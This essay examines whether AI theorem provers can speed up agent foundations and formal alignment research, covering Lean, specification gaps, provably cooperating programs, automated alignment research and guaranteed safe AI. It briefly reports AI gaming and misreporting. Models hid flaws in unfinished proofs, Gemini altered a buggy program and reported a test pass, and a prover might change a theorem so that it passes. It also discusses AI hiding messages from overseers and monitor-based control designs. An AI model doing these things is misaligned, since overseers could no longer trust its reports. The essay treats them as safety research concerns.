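# Can AI Theorem Provers Speed Up Agent Foundations and Formal Alignment Research?

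## What a theorem prover does, and what alignment research would ask of it

An AI theorem prover is an AI system that finds proofs of stated mathematical claims. Some provers write ordinary mathematical prose. Others write in the language of a proof assistant, which is software that represents definitions and proofs as code and checks every step. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in this second form in November 2026.

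AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Much of the work is experimental, but some is mathematical. Researchers in agent foundations look for mathematical concepts for reasoning about minds and goals. Others look for formal guarantees about what a particular AI system will do. Both groups write definitions and prove theorems, so AI theorem provers ought to help them, though how much depends on how much of the difficulty is in the proofs.

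### Proofs as code

Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that Lean's shared library, Mathlib, has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, any of which a new proof can use.

An MIT lecture, Freer and Subramanian (2026), gives a small example in *Lean*. A number n is defined as odd if n = 2k + 1 for some k. A proof of the Lean statement "three is odd" then consists of the number 1 and a check that 3 = 2·1 + 1. If you replace the 1 with 2, Lean rejects the file. Big theorems work the same way. Lean treats a statement as a type (the label a programming language attaches to data, such as "whole number" or "text") and a proof as data of that type, so checking the proof means checking that the data fits the label.

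A small program called the kernel makes that check. Lean's kernel has about 8,000 lines. People seldom build the full proof object by hand. They write tactics, short commands such as "split into cases" or "simplify", and the tactics build it. If a buggy tactic or a language model's guess produces a bad proof object, the kernel rejects it. This arrangement appeals for AI because the search doesn't have to be reliable as long as the kernel is sound.

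In *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026) built a simple prover that follows the usual loop. A language model receives a theorem and writes a proof in Lean. The compiler returns errors or, where the model left a gap with Lean's placeholder `sorry`, the goals still open there. The model updates its notes on what went wrong and tries again. Once a proof compiles, a second model checks that the first has not altered the theorem, which would be an easy way to pass. The team added features one at a time and tested them on 100 problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition. Repairing proofs after errors helped most, followed by keeping notes and then by library search. Sampling many new proofs without feedback rarely solved the difficult problems.

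Provers of this kind can also do autoformalization, in which an AI translates written mathematics into a proof assistant's language. People used to do this by hand. Hales led the best-known such effort, on the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres, and says it took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had generated a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

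No machine checks a proof written in prose, so someone has to read it, and readers miss mistakes. Three of the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 failed because of a sign error, and all three had only prose proofs, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. But a paper that comes with Lean code has not necessarily had its main theorem checked. Of 290 results in that release with code attached, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

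### What the kernel certifies

When a sound kernel accepts a proof, the encoded statement follows from the encoded definitions and Lean's axioms. Lean has three standard axioms, and one command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including any nonstandard ones and any introduced by `sorry`.

Kernels do have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traced the failure to a missing check; his team pushed a fix one hour after the report. An outdated copy of an independent checker had also accepted the bogus proof, because of an unrelated bug. By October Lean was shipping four extra kernels. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof of its own consistency, but de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified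 Kernels*, notes that the proof assumes set theory is consistent, that the official kernel checked it, and that the compiler could still be wrong. Some trust will always be needed, but reducing it is an engineering problem on which engineers are making visible progress.

The specification gap, the difference between a formal statement and what its authors meant, is another matter. Suppose engineers want a proof that the software running a boiler never lets the pressure go above 100 or below 10. They define the harmful states and the states that the software can reach, then ask an AI prover to show that no reachable state is harmful. In the definition, someone types "and" (∧) for "or" (∨):

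```
-- State and Reachable come earlier in the file
def Harmful (s : State) : Prop :=
  s.pressure > 100 ∧ s.pressure < 10

theorem never_harmful (s : State) (h : Reachable s) :
    ¬ Harmful s := by
  unfold Harmful
  omega
```

No number is both above 100 and below 10, so the set of harmful states is empty and the theorem holds for every boiler, including one whose software jams the gas valve open. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, which is a line of arithmetic (`omega` is a tactic for that) and doesn't use the hypothesis that the state is reachable.

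Xena gives the example of someone who encodes Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3, forgetting that Lean's natural numbers include 0. The claim is false when a, b and c are all 0, so no proof of it will ever compile, and sooner or later somebody will ask why. The boiler mistake is harder to notice because its only symptom is that the proof came easily, and with a strong prover most proofs come easily.

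As partial remedies, Freer and Subramanian recommend writing sanity-check lemmas and having a second person read the formal statement before anyone puts effort into a proof. A lemma stating that at least one harmful state exists would have caught the boiler error, but not a definition that covered high pressure and omitted low pressure, or one that got the pressure right and omitted carbon monoxide.

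AI can also write the formal statements, with mixed results. *AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites ShadowBench, a test of research-level statements on which the best agent's Lean compiled 61.8% of the time but matched the intended meaning 11.2% of the time. On a benchmark the team built themselves, their tools raised the coding agent Claude Code's rate of matching the intended meaning from 41.9% to 79.8%. No algorithm can settle in general whether a formal statement matches a passage of prose, so someone or something has to judge. In *Lean*, a talk given in April, de Moura (2026) expected AI to draft specifications but left the final "yes, this is what I meant" to people.

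In established mathematics, proving a known theorem can help confirm that the formal definitions are right. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose formal statement depends on some 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reports no known claim that anyone has carefully checked the hardest of these definitions, and it treats the existence of the proof as by far the best evidence that they are right. This is reasonable because a wrong definition would probably have made such a delicate theorem false. A new safety property has no established theorem to test its definitions against, and a wrong definition can also make the theorem easier to prove, as the boiler example shows.

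### What alignment researchers do all day

Agent foundations developed around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. Some of its veterans now form a team at Resolution, an organization that wants to automate alignment research. Gillen, in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, describes the aim as "new theory for understanding minds". Gillen argues that engineers in most fields can reason precisely about situations they have never seen, but the people building AI cannot. The team wants theory that would let them ask precise questions about how a very capable system behaves after it has learned a great deal, modified itself and dealt with other agents. Its current projects concern what concepts are, when trust is legitimate, and better foundations for game theory. None of these projects starts with a theorem that is already stated and only needs a proof. The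 team joined Resolution partly to use AI in its own work, though Gillen acknowledges that it is unclear how much this will help.

Formal alignment research in the narrower sense needs an exact statement of what a system must or must not do, called a specification, and a proof that the system meets it. One family of proposals, guaranteed safe AI, adds a mathematical model of the world in which the system acts.

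Either way, a piece of theory tends to go through the same steps. A researcher notices a confusion, finds a concept that might clear it up, and defines that concept exactly. They then state a theorem, prove it, and work out what the result means for the original confusion. Researchers constantly return to earlier steps, but the steps are distinct enough that we can ask what a prover would contribute to each.

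### Two programs that cooperate if they can prove it

A result from a 2013 MIRI workshop is small enough to follow in full. It addresses an old confusion about the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Some theorists felt that two perfectly rational players should cooperate anyway, because each will reason just as the other does. Douglas Hofstadter called this "superrationality". Others were unconvinced, and it is hard to say who is right without a precise definition of "reason just as the other does".

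One way to make it precise is to have computer programs play, each able to read the other's source code. Theorists in the 1980s had a program for this, CliqueBot, which cooperates only if the opponent's code is identical to its own. This works but is brittle, because two copies defect against each other if the notation in one is changed. Having each program simulate the other fails because each simulation would contain another, without end.

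Using proofs overcame this problem. LaVictoire, in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, traces the idea to a 2010 post on the forum LessWrong. A program called FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, made the definition exact by specifying that the proofs use Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. If those axioms are sound, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only when it has proved that the opponent will.

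Suppose two FairBots play each other. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates, and B the statement that the second does. Write □ for "Peano Arithmetic proves". By definition A = □B and B = □A, where the equals sign means that the two sides are true or false together. Mutual cooperation looks consistent with these equations, but so does mutual defection, with both statements false and neither provable.

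Löb's theorem, from 1955, breaks the tie. It applies to any formal system that includes Peano Arithmetic: if the system proves □φ → φ, then it proves φ. That is odder than it looks. The formula □φ → φ amounts to "if φ is provable, then φ is true", and one would expect a decent system to prove this about every φ. By Löb's theorem it does so only for the φ that it proves anyway. (Take φ to be a contradiction, and it follows that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's famous result.)

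The theorem that the two FairBots cooperate now takes five lines, each of them provable in Peano Arithmetic:

1. □B → A, and □A → B. This is half of the definition of each program: a proof that the other cooperates is enough to make it cooperate.
2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B). Put the two halves of line 1 together.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each.
4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). Chain line 3 to line 2.
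5. A ∧ B. Line 4 has the form □φ → φ, with "A and B" as φ, so Löb's theorem applies.

Both programs cooperate, even if different people wrote them in different programming languages. Barasz and colleagues credit the first proof to Vladimir Slepnev.

None of those five lines is difficult once line 1 is written down. The outcome depends on how FairBot is defined. Suppose instead that each program defects if it can prove that the other defects, and cooperates otherwise. If A and B are read as "defects", the same five lines prove that both programs defect. A prover could prove either theorem equally easily. Which program is worth defining is a different kind of question. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich raises a similar one in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, where he points out that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 is 35 but leaves it to mathematicians to decide whether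 anyone should care.

Interpreting the results was also difficult. FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. Barasz and colleagues argue that this is a flaw, because many things in the world are CooperateBots in this sense, including the common cold virus, and there is no reason to do them favors. They found a better program, PrudentBot, which adds a condition to FairBot's. It must also prove that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. For this second proof it uses a slightly stronger system, Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against CooperateBot.

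Routine work by a machine helped the group come up with this definition. LaVictoire recalls that they had an earlier candidate and found nothing better until two of them, Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff, wrote a program that computes how any two reasonably simple agents of this type will play. Being able to check candidates easily helped them find a better definition.

The PrudentBot paper leaves open the problem of finding a good definition of "best" under which PrudentBot is, in some sense, the best program of its kind. The obvious definition, doing best against every opponent, fails because for any program X there is an opponent that cooperates with everybody except X. A prover cannot start on this problem until somebody supplies the statement to prove. The paper also doesn't claim to have shown that rational agents will cooperate in real dilemmas. Its answer is "no, not yet", because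 real agents do not give each other perfectly reliable copies of their source code.

Here the proof took the least work of the six steps. In other projects it might take a gifted person a year, or be the reason nobody tries. Which of these steps do AI theorem provers make easier, and how much does that matter if the others take as much work as before?

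## The arguments over whether proof is the bottleneck

In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean. Together with a companion system for geometry, it reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Some agent foundations researchers were encouraged by this and argued that strong enough provers might speed up their field enough for it to succeed when it would otherwise have run out of time.

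They granted that much of the work is a search for the right formalization. But in that search, a researcher repeatedly proposes a definition, works out what follows from it, notices that something absurd follows, and changes the definition. Working out what follows requires proofs, so if each proof takes a month, the researcher can repeat this cycle at most twelve times a year.

The optimists also liked that this kind of help grows as AI improves. Most of the risks grow too, but a kernel can check a proof without anyone trusting the system that wrote it.

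By the end of 2024, some theorists expected near-superhuman provers within months and thought that colleagues without questions ready would waste the first weeks. They advised the field to agree on formal definitions for the main quantities in each branch of alignment theory, and each researcher to write a bank of 100 to 1,000 questions. They also wanted the field to insist on formal verification, because the models of the time tended to hide the flaws in proofs they couldn't finish. Their advice doesn't depend on the timing of the forecast, which was about a year early.

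In May 2026 proponents added an argument that making proofs easy to produce helps safety more than capabilities. For twenty years developers have made AI more capable mostly by trying many things and keeping whatever works, without much help from theory. A safety method for a very powerful system needs theory more, because it may have to work the first time. Guarantees also matter most if alignment turns out to be hard, since ordinary experimental methods may be enough if it is easy. And AI was improving faster at mathematics than at AI research. Proponents expected near-superhuman mathematical AI by early 2027, whereas the forecasting group AI Futures put its median date for a superhuman AI researcher at December 2028. That would leave almost two years in which proofs are easy to produce and AI research is not yet automated. The mathematical half of this forecast looks good. Resolution cites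 the disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry, as a dramatic example of what frontier models can now do.

A number theorist could easily fill a bank of 1,000 questions, but critics doubt that an alignment theorist could fill one with questions whose answers matter.

### The work before the theorem

The critics say that in most of science and philosophy, most of the work of solving a problem is turning it into well-defined mathematics. They argue that very few precise mathematical problems have solutions that would excite an economist or even a physicist, and that alignment has basically none whose solution would help much. This is a strong claim, and its defenders agree that a single tractable problem of great importance would refute it.

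The LessWrong user wingspan makes a milder version of the argument in *wingspan's Shortform*, accepting that provers will be useful. Wingspan argues that if AI becomes extremely good at mathematics before it is good at messier tasks, alignment researchers should stop proving hard theorems and work on formalizing philosophical ideas. They might write a formal definition of an "aligned agent", hand it to an AI, and get back a 50-page construction of one in Lean. But if the definition leaves out something that matters, the kernel will accept a correct construction of the wrong agent, much as it accepted the theorem about the boiler.

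In *MATS Models* (2022), a post about training alignment researchers, Wentworth paraphrases a view he got from Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. On this view, the hard step in theory is usually developing a vague intuitive story and then making it exact enough to turn an intuitive argument into a proof. At most two people can do this together, and the second should only help the first get the idea out, by asking for examples and repeating back what they have understood. The second person shouldn't suggest solutions, because it is easy to overwrite a vague idea with a different one.

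Wentworth's example is planning a party. To get ten people who could all be doing other things into one room on one night, you have to send all ten the same time and place. The general version is that a system can steer the world into a small set of outcomes only if its actions "point in the same direction". Your partner then asks what kind of mathematical object a direction is, and you try an answer. In Wentworth's first attempt, many of the actions have to pick outcomes that score in a top percentile on a certain expected log-probability, calculated from the states of the world in which the party happens. Next you check whether everything that can vary in the formula can also vary in the story, and vice versa. If they don't match, you go back to the party example.

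A prover can't help until late in this process. A chatbot could act as Soares's second person, but it would have to avoid answering half-formed thoughts with fluent formalizations.

MIRI's history gives the critics some support. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 LessWrong discussion, one commenter recalls people at MIRI saying in about 2012 to 2014 that alignment is more of a math problem than a programming problem, and trying to divide it into pieces that mathematicians would enjoy. The commenter says MIRI later mostly gave up on finishing its technical agenda in time. Another commenter explains why the pieces were awkward. Some were theorems about arbitrary programs, which vary so much that most questions about them are intractable. Others were never well defined. For instance, decision theorists would like to reason about what would follow if some false mathematical statement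 were true. No such situation exists to study, so someone has to decide by philosophical argument what properties a good theory of it should have.

Soares and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, now want AI companies to stop. A third commenter thinks today's researchers seem unable to make progress on aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), so humanity should prevent anyone from building it soon and work on augmenting human intelligence in the meantime. The commenter takes this to be essentially the position of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If the commenter is right about today's researchers, faster proofs would not remove the field's bottleneck.

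The same discussion contains some evidence against the critics. A mathematician writing a survey of AI safety for other mathematicians had Claude and GPT generate more than 100 pages of open problems to accompany it, arranged in eight research agendas. So precise problems are no longer scarce. But the critics' complaint was that solving such problems wouldn't help much, and AI can also generate many problems whose solutions wouldn't help.

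### What faster proofs would do to the whole

Some arithmetic makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose that proving takes up a share p of the time on a project and that AI makes it s times faster. Work that used to take one year now takes (1 − p) + p/s years, so the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

The values of p in the table are invented for illustration. The last column assumes that everything other than proving also becomes twice as fast.

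| Share of time spent proving | Proofs 10 times faster | Proofs take no time | Proofs 10 times faster, the rest twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5.6 |

If proving is 30% of the work, a perfect prover would speed up research only slightly more than a good one. Doubling the speed of the other 70%, without a prover, would make research 1.5 times as fast, which is a bigger gain than instant proofs would bring.

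Proponents reply that a prover does speed up the other 70%, because easier proofs make definitions easier to test. They expect the same benefit in other fields. String theorists could quickly check whether a set of axioms implies the results they want, and moral philosophers who write formally could see what a theory implies before committing to it. The group that found PrudentBot got a small version of this benefit from their program for testing candidate agents. The formula also assumes a fixed list of projects, so it leaves out those that nobody starts because the proofs look hopeless.

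Proponents themselves expect this to go further in some subjects than in others. They think people can learn to write good specifications for software, where programmers have a long tradition of exact description. Formalizing the properties of minds is much harder, and it may be the central part of alignment. Proponents also admit that a pile of results is harder to interpret outside mathematics.

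The reply is strongest when researchers already have several candidate definitions and spend their time eliminating bad ones. When they have only a vague idea, they have no definition to test yet. A prover that rejects a hundred definitions in an afternoon saves a lot of time, but someone still has to propose new ones.

### Handing over the rest of the research

Perhaps an AI could think of it. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team gave itself four years. Its plan, according to the notes to AXRP's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), was to build a trustworthy human-level AI alignment researcher and have it solve the rest of the problem.

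The plan assumes that checking research is easier than producing it. This is clearly true in mathematics, where Lean's small kernel can check a proof that only an enormous model could find. Leike bet that people with AI assistance could also judge alignment research they couldn't have done themselves.

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after Leike and Sutskever left. Leike moved to Anthropic and kept the same goal. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike wrote that the automated alignment researcher was "in sight". Claude was writing almost all of the research code for his team there and reading most of the transcripts, and it had passed the team's brainstorming interview for job candidates. Leike expects alignment researchers to be able to follow what a human-level AI researcher is doing, because the work is in their own field. But the team had spent a good part of 2025 on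 what Leike calls hard fuzzy tasks and had made little progress.

Leike thinks the plan can survive this, partly because decisions that need research taste take up only a very small part of the team's time. This is the previous section's calculation with a large p. If taste took 5% of the time, automating everything else could make the team up to 20 times faster. Such a small share is plausible for a team that mostly runs experiments, but much less plausible in agent foundations, where people may spend months deciding what to define.

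In May 2026, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argued in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that fuzzy tasks could undermine the rest of alignment research. They define these as tasks without clear evaluation criteria, on which human judgment is systematically flawed. They argue that AI agents doing such tasks could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if none of them is trying to deceive anyone. If developers train the agents on reviewers' approval, the mistakes reviewers notice will gradually disappear, leaving the ones they tend to miss. Many of these won't resemble human mistakes. Because the agents share weights and training data, they are also likely to make the same mistakes, so a second agent's check is worth less than a second human opinion.

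A commenter on Leike's post made the related objection that research involves small fuzzy judgments throughout, such as what to plot and which pattern to mention, so nobody can isolate them and check them separately. The commenter also worried about how well models will explain proofs in words. Models currently learn to do this from human mathematicians' write-ups, which will be a weaker guide once the proofs go beyond what people can do. This matters a good deal for theory, because a kernel can't check a paragraph explaining what a theorem implies for a real AI system.

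Wentworth has argued that outsourcing fails when the buyer can neither specify the product nor judge it on delivery. You can hire a stranger to build a bridge because you can say what it has to carry and then drive trucks over it. A client who wants "a solution to alignment" can't do either. One way around this is to outsource only work you can test. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) did this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* by giving their automated researchers only failures that a benchmark can measure.

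The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about the whole project, though he sees much the same difficulty. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he argues that building an AI researcher as good as the top human experts is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so anyone who thinks people could do the second should think they could do the first. His main worry is evaluation. He counts mathematics with the normal sciences, where people have strong, well-established ways of telling good work from bad. In conceptual research, such as philosophy and futurism, people mostly have to rely on thinking about the work, and their record of reaching agreement is much weaker. AI assistance may not close this gap. Carlsmith finds it hard to see how average crowd workers could evaluate new work in string theory, whatever help they had. He proposes automating the experimental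 and formal work first, then using a great deal of it to test methods for evaluating the conceptual work.

Agent foundations belongs in both of Carlsmith's categories because its theorems are mathematics and its definitions are conceptual research. Papers in the field often contain both. A plan that automates checkable work first would automate work on the theorems early and work on the definitions last.

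### Resolution's bet on theory

Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, who wrote the warning about fuzzy tasks with two others, later helped found Resolution, which launched as Sequent in June 2026. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving has awarded Resolution a grant of up to $160 million, of which $52 million depends on Resolution's hiring and computing needs.

Resolution's founders bet that theory makes automation safer to rely on. AI agents can generate far more research directions than anyone can follow, so the organization needs experiments and proofs to filter out the bad ones. A mistaken idea that passes one of these filters may fail the other. Resolution claims that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" and that even a pseudo-proof is worth hundreds. With better filters, each researcher could supervise more AI work at once.

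Resolution wants theorems about training methods, rather than proofs that a real neural network is safe. One such method is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge reach the right answer. A theorem might state that, under certain assumptions about training, the chance of unsafe behavior becomes tolerably low given enough training and data. Real training won't satisfy the assumptions exactly, so there would still be something to test by experiment even if the proof were formally checked. One theory might also fill gaps in another. For example, a proof that debate is safe at equilibrium is useless if training never reaches the equilibrium, and learning theory might show whether it does.

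Resolution largely agrees with the critics about the bottleneck. In its launch post, it suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and grants that current models have much less of the necessary judgment than the best human researchers. The founders want to collect examples of human research taste for models to learn from, but are not confident that automation will work in time.

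The filter argument works well for debate and learning theory, where people already have definitions and can state conjectures. It is weaker for Resolution's agent foundations team (Jeremy Gillen, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni), because a filter is of little use without a precise claim to test, and the team spends much of its time trying to formulate one. Gillen is also unsure how much AI will help, thinks the work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and gives higher priority to delaying superintelligence.

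### Do better provers also make AI more dangerous?

Even theorists who want better provers might hesitate to build them. Researchers train provers by rewarding correct answers, and what they learn from doing so may carry over to training AI to reason in general. When DeepMind announced AlphaProof, it also described a system built on Gemini, its general-purpose model, that tackled Olympiad problems in ordinary language. If work on provers makes superintelligence arrive sooner, alignment theorists might lose more time than they gain.

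The optimists of 2024 replied that theorems were not driving AI progress, and that if this ever changed it would be excellent news, because it would mean developers had begun to understand what they were building. They also said a careful group could keep its training techniques secret and let selected researchers use the prover as a service. They were endorsing a hypothetical project of that kind and explicitly not DeepMind's. Others doubted that such a group could afford the computing power. The theory itself is also a worry, since a full mathematical account of how neural networks learn might suggest better ways to train them.

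Part of this argument is out of date, because the big AI companies have already built strong provers for their own reasons. A theorist who asks one for a proof today probably does little to advance AI. Research on automation could still do so, because a method that makes AI agents better at alignment theory may also make them better at other research. Gillen had this worry about joining Resolution. His best guess is that it will stick to making good use of existing models and avoid work that might improve general-purpose capabilities, but he adds that the team's decision to join is not an endorsement of everything else Resolution does.

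## Proposals that rely on machine-made proofs of safety

Agent foundations has few theorems ready for a prover to work on, but guaranteed safe AI would supply a great many. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave this name to a family of proposals in which a powerful AI system proposes a plan, a design or a piece of code, and nobody acts on it until a verifier has produced a guarantee that it is safe enough. People then don't have to trust the system, or even understand it. Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees because tests can miss failures. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

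### A guarantee and its three parts

One application in the paper is a machine that makes DNA to order, with an AI system that screens each sequence for danger. The world model would describe how the structure of a molecule relates to disease. The safety specification would state which results count as harmful and how much risk is acceptable. The verifier would then have to show that each sequence the AI accepts meets the specification according to the world model. If M is the world model, a typical guarantee is

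for every probability distribution P that M allows, P(harm | output) ≤ ε,

where ε is a small number such as one in a million. M can allow many distributions because some things, such as what a particular person will do, have no reliable probabilities. The bound has to hold for all of them.

If M leaves out one of the ways DNA can hurt people, the proof is still valid, but the machine may make something dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues show how to allow for this in a simple case. If the verifier has proved that a system is safe in M for n steps, and M has at most a δ chance of being wrong at each step, then the system is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. For a system that acts once a minute, this lower bound is about 36% after a week if δ is one in 10,000, and 99% if δ is one in a million. A prover can't supply δ, so people have to estimate it by comparing M with the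 world. Their estimate may be too low if a capable AI is searching for plans that look safe in M, since some of those plans will look safe only because M is wrong about them.

Under this plan, AI would help make all three parts. Language models could write world models as probabilistic programs (programs that include random choices), and human experts would audit them. AI could also suggest specifications, criticize them, and look for cases where two candidate specifications conflict. AI would take over the proving more fully than the other parts, because an AI that can only add facts to a formal library has few ways to do harm, and a kernel can check its proofs. AI companies now have strong provers, so this part of the plan is the furthest along.

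### How much should be proved?

Two of the coauthors, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, made a stronger claim in a 2023 paper subtitled "The Only Path to Controllable AGI". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) They reason that a superhuman system might get around any safeguard except one that makes misbehavior provably impossible. Hackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware, so Tegmark and Omohundro want the proofs to cover the hardware too, down to sensors and memory chips. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a first step. His group took a neural network that had learned to add, used an automated tool to turn what it had learned into Python code, and proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, though addition is among the easiest tasks to specify. Tegmark also thinks that AGI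 without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal.

Sanjit Seshia, another coauthor, has long worked on why AI is harder to verify than ordinary software. *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence*, his 2022 paper with two colleagues, covers obstacles such as uncertain environments and learned components that nobody can specify. For example, no one can define exactly which images show a pedestrian, but engineers can define a collision, so they may be able to specify what it means for the whole car to be safe without specifying its vision system. Languages for describing driving scenarios in this way have had some practical success.

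Stuart Russell's proposal for "provably beneficial" AI models a person and an AI as players in a game. Both want to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows what they are, so the AI does best by watching, asking and accepting correction. Theorems about this game rest on assumptions about how people's behavior reflects what they want. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that most kinds of behavioral data fit many different sets of preferences, however much you collect, and that many of the methods for learning preferences fail badly if their assumptions are wrong. In 2024, they thought learned preferences needed much more work before anyone could rely on them as specifications.

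Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm instead of proving a limit on it. It would learn a range of theories that fit the data, weight them by plausibility, and block an action if the probability of harm under the weighted theories is too high. The weights should approach the correct ones as computing power increases, but they will always be approximate. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to build Scientist AI.

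Another nonprofit, Atlas Computing, concentrates on specifications. Its research agenda includes tools that infer a formal specification from old code and its tests, and interfaces that help people work with that specification.

### Viruses, chatbots and large networks

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) asks why engineers, after decades of using formal verification, still have no proofs about the physical world, even though such proofs would be very valuable. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars, engineers verified that its landing software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. According to one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk on Mars missions.

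Martinez Suñe replied that guaranteed safe AI aims to bound the risk and doesn't promise a failure rate of zero. Nora Ammann, another coauthor of the framework, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model doesn't have to be precise as long as everything in it is true. For example, predicting only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be enough for the proof.

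The DNA machine is a good test of this reply. Dickson argues that to predict what a new virus will do, you would have to simulate it for years in a whole human body, with about 36 trillion cells. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. Ammann would check only whether any of the virus's proteins can get it into a human cell. That requires a model of only a tiny patch of cell membrane, and a virus that can't enter cells can't infect anyone. She accepts that the test would also rule out some helpful gene therapies.

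This addresses the objection about the 36 trillion cells, but the biology is still daunting. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an AI safety researcher, says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proposals for proofs about biology would require something like a thousand years of progress in the field. Dickson also notes that a sequence can do harm without being a virus, for instance if someone inserts it directly into a person's cells. Ammann's question leaves such cases out, which makes it easier to answer.

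Ammann would add a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens, and a simple backup controller that takes over when they diverge. The proof then only has to show that the backup could still rescue the system if it took over within the next couple of steps. Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but says it would be pointless if you really had a guarantee. That seems a fair objection to calling the result a guarantee, but it is a weaker objection to the design, because a system with both a proof and a backup can be safer than a system with only one of them.

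Harm is harder to specify than temperature. An appendix to the framework paper defines it roughly as follows: an event harms you if it leaves you worse off than some default, and a different event would have left you better off than you are. The appendix presents this definition as a starting point, and someone still has to choose the default and put a number on how well off people are. Dickson gives misinformation as an example of something nobody can specify, since a genuine photograph can mislead people when it appears out of context. Ammann agrees that chatbots are a poor fit. She recommends the approach for things scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains, where engineers can define the states a system must never enter.

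Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the group drafted the paper, is exasperated that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they discuss whether the idea is feasible, but about general AI systems that need rigorous guarantees soon when they discuss why it matters. Ammann answers that safe applications in many narrow domains would add up, and that secure infrastructure would limit the damage a hostile AI or person could do.

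Ammann also proposes a way to get useful work out of an AI that might hide messages in its answers. If a proof shows that a problem has exactly one acceptable solution, the AI can only give that solution or decline, so it conveys at most one bit of its own choosing. A commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work consists of such problems. The fraction is probably small, though Ammann would accept a limit on the number of possible answers instead.

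The two sides mostly agree about large networks. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, a LessWrong post, calls it a "nonstarter" to apply formal methods to the learned component itself. In one project that applied toy transformers (small versions of the networks behind language models) to a toy problem, the computation needed for a proof grew almost as fast as the cube of the model's width. Ammann agrees that large networks are intractable to reason about and says that guaranteed safe AI doesn't involve doing so. Its proofs are about what an output would do in the world model, regardless of what produced it.

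Proofs of safety can mislead even for software, the easiest case. Dougherty and von Hippel (2026), in *Formal Methods are not Slopless*, describe asking an early version of Gemini to test a sorting program that had a deliberate bug. Gemini corrected the program, ran the test, and reported a pass. An AI asked to prove something about complicated code can similarly prove it about a simpler version. You can ask for a proof that also covers the compiler and the chip, but then somebody has to review the formal descriptions of both. Dougherty and von Hippel are working on verified software anyway. They call stronger provers "the cherry on top" and think progress depends mainly on getting specifications out of people and checking them, along with hardened checkers.

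### Estimates where proofs are out of reach

Paul Christiano, a coauthor of the PrudentBot paper, founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose researchers do want to make claims about the network itself. They think good estimates about large networks may be feasible even where proofs are not. They study heuristic arguments, which are structured estimates that people can revise when new considerations appear.

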